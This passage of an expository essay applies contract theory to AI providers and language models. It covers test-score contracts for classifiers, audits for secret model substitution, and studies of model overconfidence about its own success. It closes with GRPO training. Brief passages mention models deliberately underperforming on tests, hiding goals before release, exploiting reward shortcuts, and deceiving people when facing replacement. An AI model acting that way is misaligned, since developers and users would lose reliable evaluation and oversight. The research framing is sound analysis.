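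If highly qualified providers really did do better with outcome pay than with guideline pay, the less qualified providers must have done somewhat worse with it, since the two contracts had similar effects on average. A health department could then offer outcome pay to highly qualified providers and guideline pay to the rest. It would use qualifications as a signal of ability to choose a provider's contract, without paying anyone for having them. This policy would need its own trial, partly because providers might object to different terms for the same work.

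### Nobody was paid for ability

None of these studies compares pay for results with pay for measured ability. Safelite had no separate measure of an installer's ability, so Lazear used output instead. In India, the researchers compared providers by qualification, but both contracts rewarded performance on the job. The marking task in Rwanda was a suitable test of ability, but the researchers paid every teacher the same fixed amount for taking it.

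The Rwandan experiment could test pay for measured ability directly by adding a third contract, with a bonus for teachers who score in the top fifth on a marking task taken before the school year starts. Nothing a teacher did in class could change that score, so the linear model predicts that the bonus would not increase effort. Advertising it might still attract more able applicants. The two lotteries would then show whether better recruits made up for the effort that performance pay would have produced.

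The existing results don't show which contract would work better. Teachers who did better on the marking task tended to have pupils who learned more, which supports paying for ability. But if performance pay did attract better teachers, neither the exam nor the marking task identified them, so a bonus for high scores might have gone to other people.

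## Buying a trained model or AI work from a provider

The owner of the software firm now wants a program that sorts customers' invoices into the right accounts, and she hires another company, the agent, to train it. The company knows how much training data it paid for, and it may know how good the program is. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, point out that money can align human workers with a goal, but that it is less clear how AI agents respond to incentives. The owner can set that question aside because she is paying the company rather than the program.

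### Paying for a test score

*Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a provider who trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, for a buyer who can't see how many examples he trains it on. She tests it on her own examples, called a validation set, and pays according to the number j that it gets right. The provider doesn't mind risk. Payments can't be negative or exceed the buyer's fixed budget B.

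Suppose the provider can use a small dataset at a cost of c₁ or a large one at a cost of c₂, and write f₁(j) and f₂(j) for the probabilities of each score. The contract that gets him to use the large dataset on the smallest budget pays B for any score that is at least as likely with the large dataset as with the small one, and nothing for any other score. The budget is

B = (c₂ − c₁)/D, where D = ½ Σ |f₂(j) − f₁(j)|

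D is how much the large dataset raises his chance of being paid, so B times D just covers the extra cost. Saig and colleagues prove that the buyer's problem is equivalent to finding the most powerful statistical test, which the Neyman-Pearson lemma describes. In effect, she tests the hypothesis that the provider skimped and pays him if she rejects it.

For example, let the small dataset cost nothing and the large one cost 2, in thousands of dollars. The classifier turns out either good, and right 90% of the time, or poor, and right 50% of the time. It is good with probability 3/4 if the provider uses the large dataset and 1/4 if he uses the small one. The formula then gives these contracts:

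| Items in the test | Score needed | Payment for reaching it | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.00 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 8 | 4.57 | 3.25 |
| 100 | 74 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

The owner pays less with a longer test because a provider who skimps is less likely to pass by luck. But the payment can't fall below 4, since even a perfect test shows only whether the classifier is good, and training on the small dataset can also produce a good one. In Saig and colleagues' data, most of the variation in scores came from the test rather than the training, so a longer test would probably help more there than in this example.

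A linear contract would have to pay 10 times the fraction correct, however long the test, because the large dataset raises average accuracy by only 0.2. With ten items, paying 11.50 for a perfect score and nothing otherwise would cost the owner 3.01 on average, compared with 3.25 under the threshold contract.

### One score with two uses

Suppose the owner uses the ten-item test and pays 4.57 for a score of 8 or more. She can be confident that the provider used the large dataset, because the contract makes doing so worthwhile for him. Before seeing the score, she is therefore 75% sure that the classifier is good. A pass raises this to 98%, and a fail lowers it to 18%. The score is an ability signal, and she can use it to decide whether to install the classifier.

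The same score is also an outcome signal about the provider, whose pay depends on it. If the score is a fail, the owner withholds payment even though she believes the provider did what she wanted. If the provider expected her to pay anyway, it would have no reason to buy the data.

If she paid a fixed fee instead, he would use the small dataset. The test would still be useful to her, since a pass would raise her confidence in the classifier from 25% to 85%.

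### Learning curves

To write the contract, the owner has to know how likely each score is for each dataset size. A learning curve shows how accuracy rises with the number of training examples. Saig and colleagues took curves from a public database, mainly for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, with training sets of 16 to 32,768 examples. They also studied a buyer with only a small pilot dataset, who trains classifiers on parts of it and extends the resulting curve to larger sizes.

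When the buyer underestimated how accurate the classifier could be, she lost a little accuracy, but when she overestimated it even slightly, accuracy collapsed. The cheapest contract leaves the provider almost no margin, so if it requires slightly too much accuracy, the effort becomes unprofitable and his best response is to use the smallest dataset. A buyer who is unsure how accurate the classifier can be should therefore set a low requirement.

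The required budget also depends on how easily the test can distinguish the dataset she wants from cheaper ones. Two training methods each needed 23,170 examples to reach about 94% accuracy, but one required a much larger budget.

When the provider can choose among many dataset sizes, a contract with a single passing score is still best if a higher score is always stronger evidence of more data and extra spending brings diminishing returns. Finding the best all-or-nothing contract is NP-hard in general. In the experiments, however, the best contract had a single passing score in more than 85% of cases, and limiting the buyer to simple contracts usually raised the budget she needed by less than 1%.

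### When the best possible accuracy is unknown

A disappointing score may also mean that the task is hard. Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, treat this problem separately from hidden effort. In their model, average accuracy after training on n examples is

1 − θ − d/nᵖ

where θ is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, d reflects the complexity of the training method and p is the rate at which more data helps.

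The first contract is linear and pays the provider a share of the measured accuracy. If the buyer values accuracy and money in the same units, the share is 1/(p + 1)^((p+1)/p). When p is 1/2, this is 30%. The provider then collects 44% as many examples as the buyer would choose with full information, and she gets 70% of the profit she would make with that information. For any p, she gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of her full-information profit.

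This contract needs only a one-item test, because a provider who doesn't mind risk cares only about his average score. The share also doesn't depend on θ, so the buyer can use it without knowing how hard the task is, if data are cheap enough and θ isn't too high. Linear contracts look much worse in *Delegated Classification* because its buyer wants to limit her largest possible payment, whereas this buyer cares about average profit.

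Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume a test long enough to make its noise negligible, so that they can study an unknown θ by itself. The required test length grows only with the logarithm of d, while the amount of training data needed grows in proportion to d. A buyer can therefore have enough data to judge a classifier accurately but not enough to train one.

If the provider knows θ, he can pretend that an easy task is hard. The buyer's best response is to offer a menu of contracts, as she would to a manager who knows his own ability. She pays the provider a rent on easy tasks and accepts too little data on hard ones.

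More realistically, the provider learns how hard the task is while working on it. If the two possible values of θ are far apart, the buyer can ask for enough data in either case to reveal which one applies. If they are close together, she does better to demand the same accuracy for both. In numerical examples, the better of these two contracts earned her nearly as much as she would earn from a fully informed provider, except when the gap between the two values was intermediate.

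### Checking which model answered

A provider that runs a language model for customers decides how to handle each request, and customers can't see that decision. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes model substitution, in which a provider bills for a large model but secretly answers with a smaller one. This is hard to detect because customers see only text, and a dishonest provider can recognize test questions or mix answers from both models.

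An audit that tries to identify the model is an action signal. *API-TAIL* (2026) counts responses that the advertised model would be unlikely to give and compares the count with what honest providers would produce. Because honest providers configure the same model in different ways, the paper checks the method on 26 honest services. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of answers that come from a substituted model. The estimate was 53% when a different model gave all the answers, and 4% when the same model ran at a slightly different randomness setting. The audit can thus tell a swap from an honest adjustment, but it understated the swap by almost half.

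### A cheap check and an expensive one

A buyer who pays for quality doesn't have to identify the model, but judging quality also costs money. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, gives the example of a customer who buys code. She can check almost for free whether it compiles, then decide whether to pay a programmer to review it.

Inspection can use up all the value of a deal. Suppose a good model costs the provider 1 to run and is worth 2 to the buyer, a bad model costs nothing to run and is worth nothing, and only an inspection costing 1 can tell them apart. The buyer has to pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, which leaves her no gain.

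*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) develops this model and applies it to data on language models. The buyer announces which results of the cheap check will lead her to run the second check, and what she will pay in each case. Computers can find the best contract efficiently if the provider has only a few models to choose from. They can also do so if the two checks are independent, higher scores point to costlier models and the buyer wants the provider to use the most expensive one. In that case, she needs to pay for only one combination of results. In general, even approximating the best contract is NP-hard.

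A buyer can save money by inspecting at random. If she halves the chance of an inspection and doubles the payment that follows a good one, the provider's incentives don't change and her inspection bill halves on average. She can repeat this forever, so there is no best contract. This resembles Mirrlees's scheme, but with rare, enormous rewards instead of rare, severe punishments. A best contract does exist if the buyer can't commit to a probability of inspecting, or if an inspection can only lower the payment.

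One case study used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with judgments of how well different models answered them. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The free check was whether an answer had at least 250 characters. A person could also compare the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, at an assumed cost of $0.30. An answer that won this comparison was worth an assumed $2 to the buyer.

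Under the best contract, the buyer pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. The buyer inspects every short answer and pays $0.47 if the answer wins. The provider then chooses GPT-4o, and the buyer makes $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without selective inspection.

By the published figures, a flat fee of a fraction of a cent would have been enough to get the provider to use GPT-4o Mini, the cheapest of the three models to run, and the buyer would have made about $0.88. To get GPT-4o, she pays the provider about $0.05 per answer, roughly eleven times what the model costs him, plus $0.03 for inspections. When Saig, Garbuz and colleagues resampled the prompts, selective inspection was strictly better about 90% of the time, with gains from 1.5% to 21%.

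The contract also assumes that the provider can change only the model. If he told GPT-4o Mini to keep every answer under 250 characters, he would earn more than by using GPT-4o honestly, as long as at least about 10% of those answers won. When GPT-4o Mini gave answers that short without being told to, they won 39% of the time. Those were probably replies to simpler questions, so the rate might be lower if every answer had to be short, but it could fall a long way before he lost the advantage. The buyer would also have to inspect every answer.

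The other case study used SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs with tests that show whether a program has fixed them. The provider had six models, and the buyer always wanted the best one, GPT-5. The buyer runs two initial tests and can then run eight more. If testing is cheap, she should run the further tests only after two successes. If it is more expensive, she should run them only after two failures, and if it is very expensive, she should never run them.

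Here too, the buyer might do better to accept a weaker model. GPT-5 fixed 65% of the bugs and GPT-5 Mini 60%, but GPT-5 cost almost eight times as much to run. On these figures, a buyer with a single test would have to pay the provider about eleven times GPT-5's cost to keep him from using GPT-5 Mini. The calculations assume that test results are independent. When Saig, Garbuz and colleagues allowed for correlation, the contracts stayed simple but became more expensive.

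### Choosing a model and how long it runs

Many providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. This rewards them for long answers and for using cheap models. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a buyer who pays a share α of the value of the result instead. The provider secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens x that it spends. Accuracy, in percent, is

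q = M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. With a cost of c per token, the provider keeps adding tokens until the next one costs as much as it earns him:

x = (1/k) ln(α/τ), where τ = c/(Mk)

If the share is below τ, the provider doesn't run the model at all. If only one model existed, the buyer's best share would be √τ. With two models, quality jumps at the share where the provider switches from the cheap one to the better one.

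Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small, freely available models on two sets of test questions, adding to each curve the number of tokens the model uses before it produces any correct answers. The table applies their figures for two Llama models to MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They assume that the larger model costs four times as much per token.

| Provider's share | Model he uses | Tokens | Accuracy | What the buyer keeps |
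|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.137 | Smaller | 509 | 43% | 37.2 |
| Just under 0.367 | Smaller | 695 | 47% | 30.0 |
| 0.367 | Larger | 592 | 70% | 44.6 |
| 0.500 | Larger | 657 | 74% | 36.8 |

The buyer should offer 0.367, just enough to make the provider switch to the larger model. A slightly lower offer is the worst choice in the table, because she pays almost the same rate and still gets the smaller model. In the basic model of the salesman, a small error in β did little harm because effort changed smoothly. Here the provider's choice jumps from one model to the other, so the buyer has to know the offer at which he switches.

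Sreenivas and Larson then replaced the provider with a learning program that tried models and token budgets over 2,000 rounds. It switched models at a share of 0.409, and in most other pairings it also came within 10–15% of the prediction. This is only modest support for the theory, because the researchers built the form of the theoretical solution into the program's inputs, chose most token costs so that a switch would occur, and used a single random seed. When they asked three larger language models to make the provider's choices, all three moved toward the better model as the share rose, but spent too few tokens.

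The buyer in this model checks every answer against a known solution for free. A fixed cost of checking wouldn't change the best share, but a high enough cost would make the deal not worthwhile. The model doesn't cover the many customers who hire an AI provider for work that has no answer key.

### Buyers who can leave

Most customers can also cancel at any time. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that contracts that would work for a fixed period can fail when the customer is free to cancel.

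Suppose the buyer pays for each success and leaves after the first, as she might if she needed a single proof. The provider gets one payment whichever model he uses, so he wants the model that reaches a success most cheaply. If a model costs c per attempt and succeeds with probability p, he expects to spend c/p. In data that Velasevic and colleagues use, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03 per attempt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time at a cost of 8.05. The provider would expect to spend 44.3 with Opus and 16.1 with Sonnet. A larger payment wouldn't lead him to choose Opus, because he would receive it with either model.

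When the number of tasks is fixed, the contract with the lowest average payment pays the provider only if every task succeeds, like the bonus for ten out of ten on the invoice test. But if the buyer leaves after the first failure, the record always ends with a failure, so this contract never pays and the provider uses the cheaper model.

Velasevic and colleagues look for a contract that makes it worthwhile for the provider to use the better model, whatever rule the buyer follows in deciding when to leave. The contract with the smallest budget bases payment on the likelihood ratio of the whole record of results under the two models. The budget rises when the better model costs more or when its results are harder to tell apart from the cheaper model's. A buyer who doesn't know how probable the results are under each model can use an approximation based only on the results she observes.

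## Whether a language model knows its own ability

The provider who trained the invoice program was a company, so it could want money, turn down a contract and know things the owner didn't. Suppose the owner now trains the program herself. She still sets a rule that turns results into rewards, but the agent is the model. Only some of the contract's assumptions about the agent have a counterpart when the agent is a model.

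| Assumption in the contract model | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| The agent works for a wage | A reward, which changes the model instead of paying it |
| He can refuse the job | None |
| Effort is costly to him | Only if the developer puts a cost into the reward |
| He dislikes risk | None in ordinary training |
| His ability is fixed | None until training stops |
| He may know his ability when the principal doesn't | Depends on the model |

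### From a contract to a training run

A commission costs the owner money, while a training reward is only a number in a calculation. Much of the theory depends on this difference. In Li's model, the owner weakens type L's commission to save the rent she would otherwise pay type H. A developer who gives a reward of 10 instead of 1 is no poorer, so she has no rent to save. She also doesn't have to match an outside offer, so the salary α, which persuaded the salesman to sign, has no purpose in training.

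Long reasoning uses a lot of computing power, which the developer pays for. She can include that cost in the model's reward by setting the reward to βy − κn, where n is the number of tokens the model uses and κ is the penalty per token. The best-scoring behavior then depends only on the ratio β/κ, just as the salesman's effort depended on β/c. If κ is zero, any positive β favors the same behavior.

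Ordinary training raises the average reward without accounting for how much the reward varies, which corresponds to an R of zero. Noise in the reward still makes learning less accurate, but the developer doesn't have to add a risk premium to the reward.

The salesman's ability, a, is also fixed before the contract begins, and his commission affects only his effort. But training changes the parameters that determine both what a model can do and what it tends to do. The closest human parallel is the managers in Camargo and colleagues' study, who gained skills by working hard. Once training stops, the parameters no longer change, and it makes sense again to treat ability as fixed. Whether the model knows its own ability is therefore mainly a question about evaluation and use.

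Some researchers expect AI agents to acquire the missing features once they start working. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) describe a labor market in which AI agents earn pay, accept or reject jobs, and bear the cost of their own computing. Each agent doesn't fully know its ability but can learn more by running costly tests on itself. The researchers expect an agent's estimate of its ability to be generally more accurate than its public reputation, because the agent has private as well as public information. Studies of current models can test this claim.

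### Having an ability, predicting it and exploiting it

Li's type H manager can do the job well, can predict how well he will do it, and uses that prediction to get better terms from the owner. A language model might have the ability without being able to predict its success. It might also predict well and simply report the prediction, which would give the owner a free signal of ability. Adverse selection returns only if the model uses its prediction to get a result that the developer would not have agreed to with the same information. A model that can't predict its own success is more like the graduate whose ability nobody knows.

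In an early study, Kadavath and co-authors (2022) measured whether language models could tell which questions they would answer correctly. More recent studies use longer tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python problems in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). They asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each problem, and separately had it try. They turned off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise use it to solve the problem before giving its estimate.

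Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still tended to give higher estimates for the problems they would solve than for those they wouldn't. A statistic called AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Newer and larger models generally had no higher AUROC, although the Claude models seemed to be improving.

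*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files of a real program. Before estimating its chances, a model could read the program but not change or run it. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used TBLite, which has 100 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. The models in that study saw only the task description before estimating their chances. The predicted rates below are averages, some calculated from the published gaps.

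| Model | Tasks | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 70% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 99% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 64% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 80% | 42% |

On SWE-bench Pro, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, the 95% intervals for GPT and Claude extend down to about 0.5, the value expected from random guessing, so even their results might be due to chance.

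Predictions on TBLite differ much less between models than results do. GLM-5.2, a large model, succeeded 31 percentage points more often than the small Qwen3.5-9B, but its average prediction was only about 6 points higher. On one task from a harder set, Terminal-Bench 2.1, both models predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. Across the whole set, the gap between predicted and actual success was 15 points for GLM, 24 for Tmax and 41 for Qwen.

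Starting a task doesn't reliably help a model judge whether it will succeed. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), models halfway through long tasks had an average confidence of 77% and went on to succeed 31% of the time. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through a set of software bugs, and only one of the ten models they tested became much less overconfident. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its own skill at a kind of task, based on a description of the task, was a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance.

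### Acting on a prediction

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act on their predictions. They offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for an incorrect one. The model could accept or decline each contract, and it saw the results of its earlier attempts. On average, the model could solve half of the problems, so accepting every contract would break even, while a model with perfect foresight would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

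By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Being more selective made better use of its limited ability to tell the problems apart, though that ability had not improved. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its decisions and roughly broke even.

The models' decisions were close to rational given their own estimates. Each model tended to accept a contract when its estimate was above some cutoff, and the cutoffs implied that all the models were risk-averse. That doesn't mean that training needs a risk premium after all, because the risk aversion appeared in finished models prompted to maximize profit. The results show that models can base decisions on their predictions, but the experiment doesn't test for adverse selection, because the models had no incentive to hide those predictions from the experimenters.

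A model that deliberately underperformed on a test would be using knowledge of its own ability strategically, as a type H manager does when he poses as type L. But Barkan and colleagues expect overconfidence to make current models miss their target score by a noticeable margin.

Overconfidence would also defeat the menu of contracts that sorts managers in Li's model. In the software firm, with a 40% chance of type H, suppose a type L manager believes he is type H. He values both contracts at 1.067, so the slightly higher salary the owner added to type H's contract leads him to choose it. The owner then learns nothing from his choice. She makes 0.433 from him instead of 0.322, because he has accepted a job that is actually worth less to him than his outside offer. For a menu to sort agents, therefore, their ability must be private and they must also judge it correctly.

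### What an outsider can predict

Private knowledge gives an agent an advantage only if the principal can't get the same knowledge another way. A developer can run a model thousands of times and count its successes, which no employer can do with a salesman. In the figures from Kaddour and colleagues, a model's overall success rate would have been a better forecast than the model's own predictions. They report Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each estimate and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The models' predictions before the attempt scored 0.33 for GPT, 0.77 for Gemini and 0.34 for Claude. Giving each model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

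This outsider needs earlier results on similar tasks and can't tell an easy task from a hard one. A fairer comparison is with another model that sees the same question. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, then compared the models in pairs. If a model's confidence reflects its own particular strengths, a model that is confident about a question should tend to outperform one that isn't. Moran and Whiting found almost no such tendency after adjusting for differences in overall ability. A model's self-assessment matched other models' performance about as well as its own. The self-assessments seemed to reflect how hard a question is for language models in general.

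Moran and Whiting read the models' reasoning and found that the apparent exception in mathematics was not good evidence of self-knowledge. Some models had worked out the problem when asked only whether they could, which reveals a lot about their ability but doesn't require them to know it beforehand.

A model's answers may not reveal everything it has computed about its chances of being correct. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on hidden states, the numbers inside a model as it processes a question, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Over full sets of questions, another model's hidden states predicted this about as well as the model's own.

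That comparison could have missed some private knowledge, because the models were both right or both wrong on 75–80% of the questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the classifiers only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% in factual recall and none in mathematics. This is the best evidence here that a model contains private information about its ability, but the advantage is small and the main tests used models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

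Training a model to judge its own answers doesn't seem to give it a larger advantage over other judges. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model to predict whether answers were correct, including their own and each other's. Neither had an advantage in judging its own answers, and using a stronger model as the judge mattered more. The models made these predictions after the answer was given, when they had more information.

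An employer can't look inside a salesman's head, but a developer can read a model's hidden states, so information inside the model need not stay private. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), classifiers that read these states before the model answered could predict whether it would succeed. On one task, with GPT-OSS-20B set to reason at length, a simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.64 and a more flexible one had 0.76. A customer who sees only the model's text can't run this test, so the information may be hidden from the customer but not from the developer.

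*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations of its own choices helped to predict its behavior better than other models' explanations of those choices, even when the other models were stronger. This is evidence that a model has some private knowledge of how it will behave, which is different from knowing whether it will succeed. Zhang and colleagues expected an agent to know itself better than the public does, but for the models tested so far, the public record looks more accurate about success.

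### Ability that one attempt misses

An outsider can also misjudge a model, especially after testing it only once on each task. Suvarna and colleagues provide figures for comparing Qwen3.5-9B with Tmax-9B, the same model after further training on terminal tasks.

| Share of tasks solved | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B |
|---|---|---|
| TBLite, one attempt | 42.0% | 55.1% |
| TBLite, at least once in 32 attempts | 85.0% | 84.0% |
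| Terminal-Bench 2.1, one attempt | 21.6% | 31.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, at least once in 32 attempts | 56.2% | 61.8% |

On TBLite, further training made the model more reliable but did not increase the number of tasks it could sometimes solve. A single attempt at each task would have missed half of the tasks the original model could sometimes solve. On the harder set, training also added five tasks to the 50 that the original model had solved within 32 attempts each. The model may have gained new ability, or the original model might have solved those five with more attempts.

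Solving a task once in 32 attempts is of limited use if nobody can tell which attempt worked. When Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen choose the best of its 32 attempts at each TBLite task, 54.2% of its choices were correct. Tmax achieved a similar 55.1% with a single attempt and far less computing. GLM-5.2, choosing from the same attempts as Qwen, was right 64.6% of the time. Qwen therefore often failed to recognize its own correct attempts, and a better judge could find some of the ones it missed.

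Training changed the model's success rate more than its predictions of its own success. Tmax was 16 points less overconfident than Qwen on TBLite, but about 13 of those points came from succeeding more often and only 3 from predicting less success.

For the owner, "ability" depends on what she plans to do with the model. If she will use the model's first attempt at each program, one attempt per task is the right test. If she plans to train the model further or check many attempts automatically, she should test it with many attempts. In the contract model, however, ability is a single number, a, that is the same in every test.

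### The dispute over agency rents

People were arguing about whether contract theory is useful for understanding AI long before most of these studies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a future in which AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what people want, and gradually gain influence over society. The economist Robin Hanson took this to mean that AI systems would collect enormous agency rents, which are the gains agents make because principals can't monitor them perfectly, such as the information rent of a type H manager.

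Hanson objected that economists have studied agency for decades without finding that smarter agents cause greater losses. Their models usually assume that the agent reasons perfectly, yet they don't predict huge rents. He also argued that only certain information causes trouble, such as information about ability and effort, and he saw no obvious reason why smarter agents should have more of it. He thought anyone who believes AI is different should produce a model that shows why.

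The studies of self-prediction partly support him. More capable models have not generally been better at telling the tasks they can do from the ones they can't, although GLM-5.2 was less overconfident than the two small models. His use of rents to measure the danger is weaker. In Li's model, the owner can eliminate type H's rent by giving up on type L's effort. In the software firm, with a 40% chance of type H and λ at 1.5, this leaves her profit 0.15 lower than if she knew the manager's type, even though nobody collects a rent. A model in training receives no pay, so its rent is zero however badly it behaves.

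Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied to Hanson that the principal-agent literature provides little evidence either way. Christiano had told them that his scenario didn't need unusually large rents, because AI systems could collect ordinary rents and later use them to gain power, which the models don't cover. Carlier and Davidson also pointed out that standard models assume enforceable contracts and paid agents, and rarely include an agent more capable than the principal.

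Carlier and Davidson thought that the missing wage would make little difference, because something else the AI cares about, such as computing power, could take its place. That could work for a deployed agent that can acquire computing power and use it for its own purposes, but not in training, where the model keeps nothing and the reward changes the model itself. The missing wage is therefore a more serious obstacle in training than they suggest.

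Enforcement is less of a problem in training because the developer controls the updates and needs neither the model's consent nor a court. It matters more when a deployed agent can spend money or operate other computers, and a human institution would have to stop it from breaking the rules.

Another of their objections does apply to training. Most contract models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, but a developer who rewards a model for passing tests may not have thought of every way to pass them. She can use contract theory to work out how to discourage a shortcut she knows about, but it won't help her discover others.

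Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more optimistic about the theory. They consider systems in which one AI agent, the supervisor, divides a job among several worker agents and combines their work. Each worker reads documents and produces reasoning that the supervisor doesn't see. The supervisor could ask for all of it, but reading it would take up its limited context window (the amount of text it can process at once) and defeat the purpose of delegating.

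This is a convincing case of hidden information, but most of that information is not about the worker's own ability. When a worker learns something from a document after receiving its task, it has what Rasmusen calls hidden knowledge, and the problem is one of moral hazard. Rauba and colleagues also accept that hidden information does no harm if agents report truthfully and share the supervisor's goals, so they rely on experiments in which models facing replacement or conflicting goals deceived people or acted against them.

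They add that it is natural to treat language models as maximizing something, because developers train them to optimize an objective. But training only makes high-scoring behavior more likely, which alone doesn't show that the finished model pursues a high score. The choices in the $1 contracts are better evidence, but only that a model pursues a goal given in its prompt.

Rauba and colleagues concede that the idea of a contract is "ill-defined" for language models, and suggest treating a model's public release as the moment of signing. Adverse selection would then mean that a model hides its type before release, where its type is whether its goals match the developer's, not how able it is. Models' poor predictions of their own success on coding tasks are therefore weak evidence against this argument. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is more relevant, since its finding suggests that models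 may have some private knowledge of how they will behave. A developer worried about hidden goals would have to test for that knowledge and its strategic use separately from ability.

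## Training a reasoning model on correct answers

The owner of the software firm now has a language model and several thousand bookkeeping problems with known answers. She can train the model by having it try the problems and rewarding correct answers, a method researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suits mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can easily check the result. The reward depends on the outcome, but developers also estimate the model's ability and use those estimates to adjust the reward and decide which problems to train on.

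### From an answer to an update

Training repeats four steps. The model writes several answers to a problem. A program scores each one, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The developer subtracts a baseline from each score. The training program then changes the model's parameters so that answers with a positive remainder become more likely and those with a negative remainder become less likely.

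A language model picks each token at random, with probabilities that depend on its parameters. Write π(y | x) for the probability that it gives answer y to problem x, R(x, y) for the score and b(x) for the baseline. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the average score, J, fastest:

∇J = E[(R(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the slopes with respect to all the parameters, so ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make answer y more likely. The formula multiplies this direction by the answer's advantage, R − b, and averages over answers. There are too many possible answers to average over all of them, so the training program averages over the few that the model wrote.

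The baseline doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all the answers must add up to 1, so an equal push on every answer cancels out:

E[b · ∇ log π] = b · Σ π · (∇π/π) = b · ∇(Σ π) = b · ∇1 = 0

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) gives this argument for any baseline that depends only on the problem. The baseline still changes how much the update varies from one sample of answers to the next.

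An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the score and uses its prediction as the baseline. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the group's average score is the baseline. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation:

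A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 were correct, the advantages would be 0.58 and −1.73. An answer therefore counts for more when its result, correct or wrong, is the rarer one.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model, and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. DeepSeek found a critic hard to train because a model that reasons at length may later revise what it wrote, so the first half of an answer predicts its final score poorly. In one comparison on mathematics problems, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but nearly matched it after careful tuning.

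DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, and the reward gave equal weight to correctness and to following the required format. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The group average is a slightly flawed baseline because it includes the score of the answer being judged. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) notes that a baseline can bias the update unless it is independent of the sampled answer. Here the effect is small because the other 15 scores don't depend on that answer. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, including the answer's own score makes the average update 1/16 smaller but doesn't change its direction.

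### Taking ability out of the reward

The group's average score estimates the model's pass rate, p, which is its current ability on that problem. Subtracting that average from each score removes variation that ability predicts, as the graduate's contract did by deducting money for a good result on an ability test.

The baseline is only analogous to the deduction from the graduate's pay. The deduction reduced the risk in his pay, whereas a good baseline lets the developer estimate the right update from fewer answers. The graduate also had a reason to fail his test, but training gives a model no such reason because the update treats the baseline as a fixed number.

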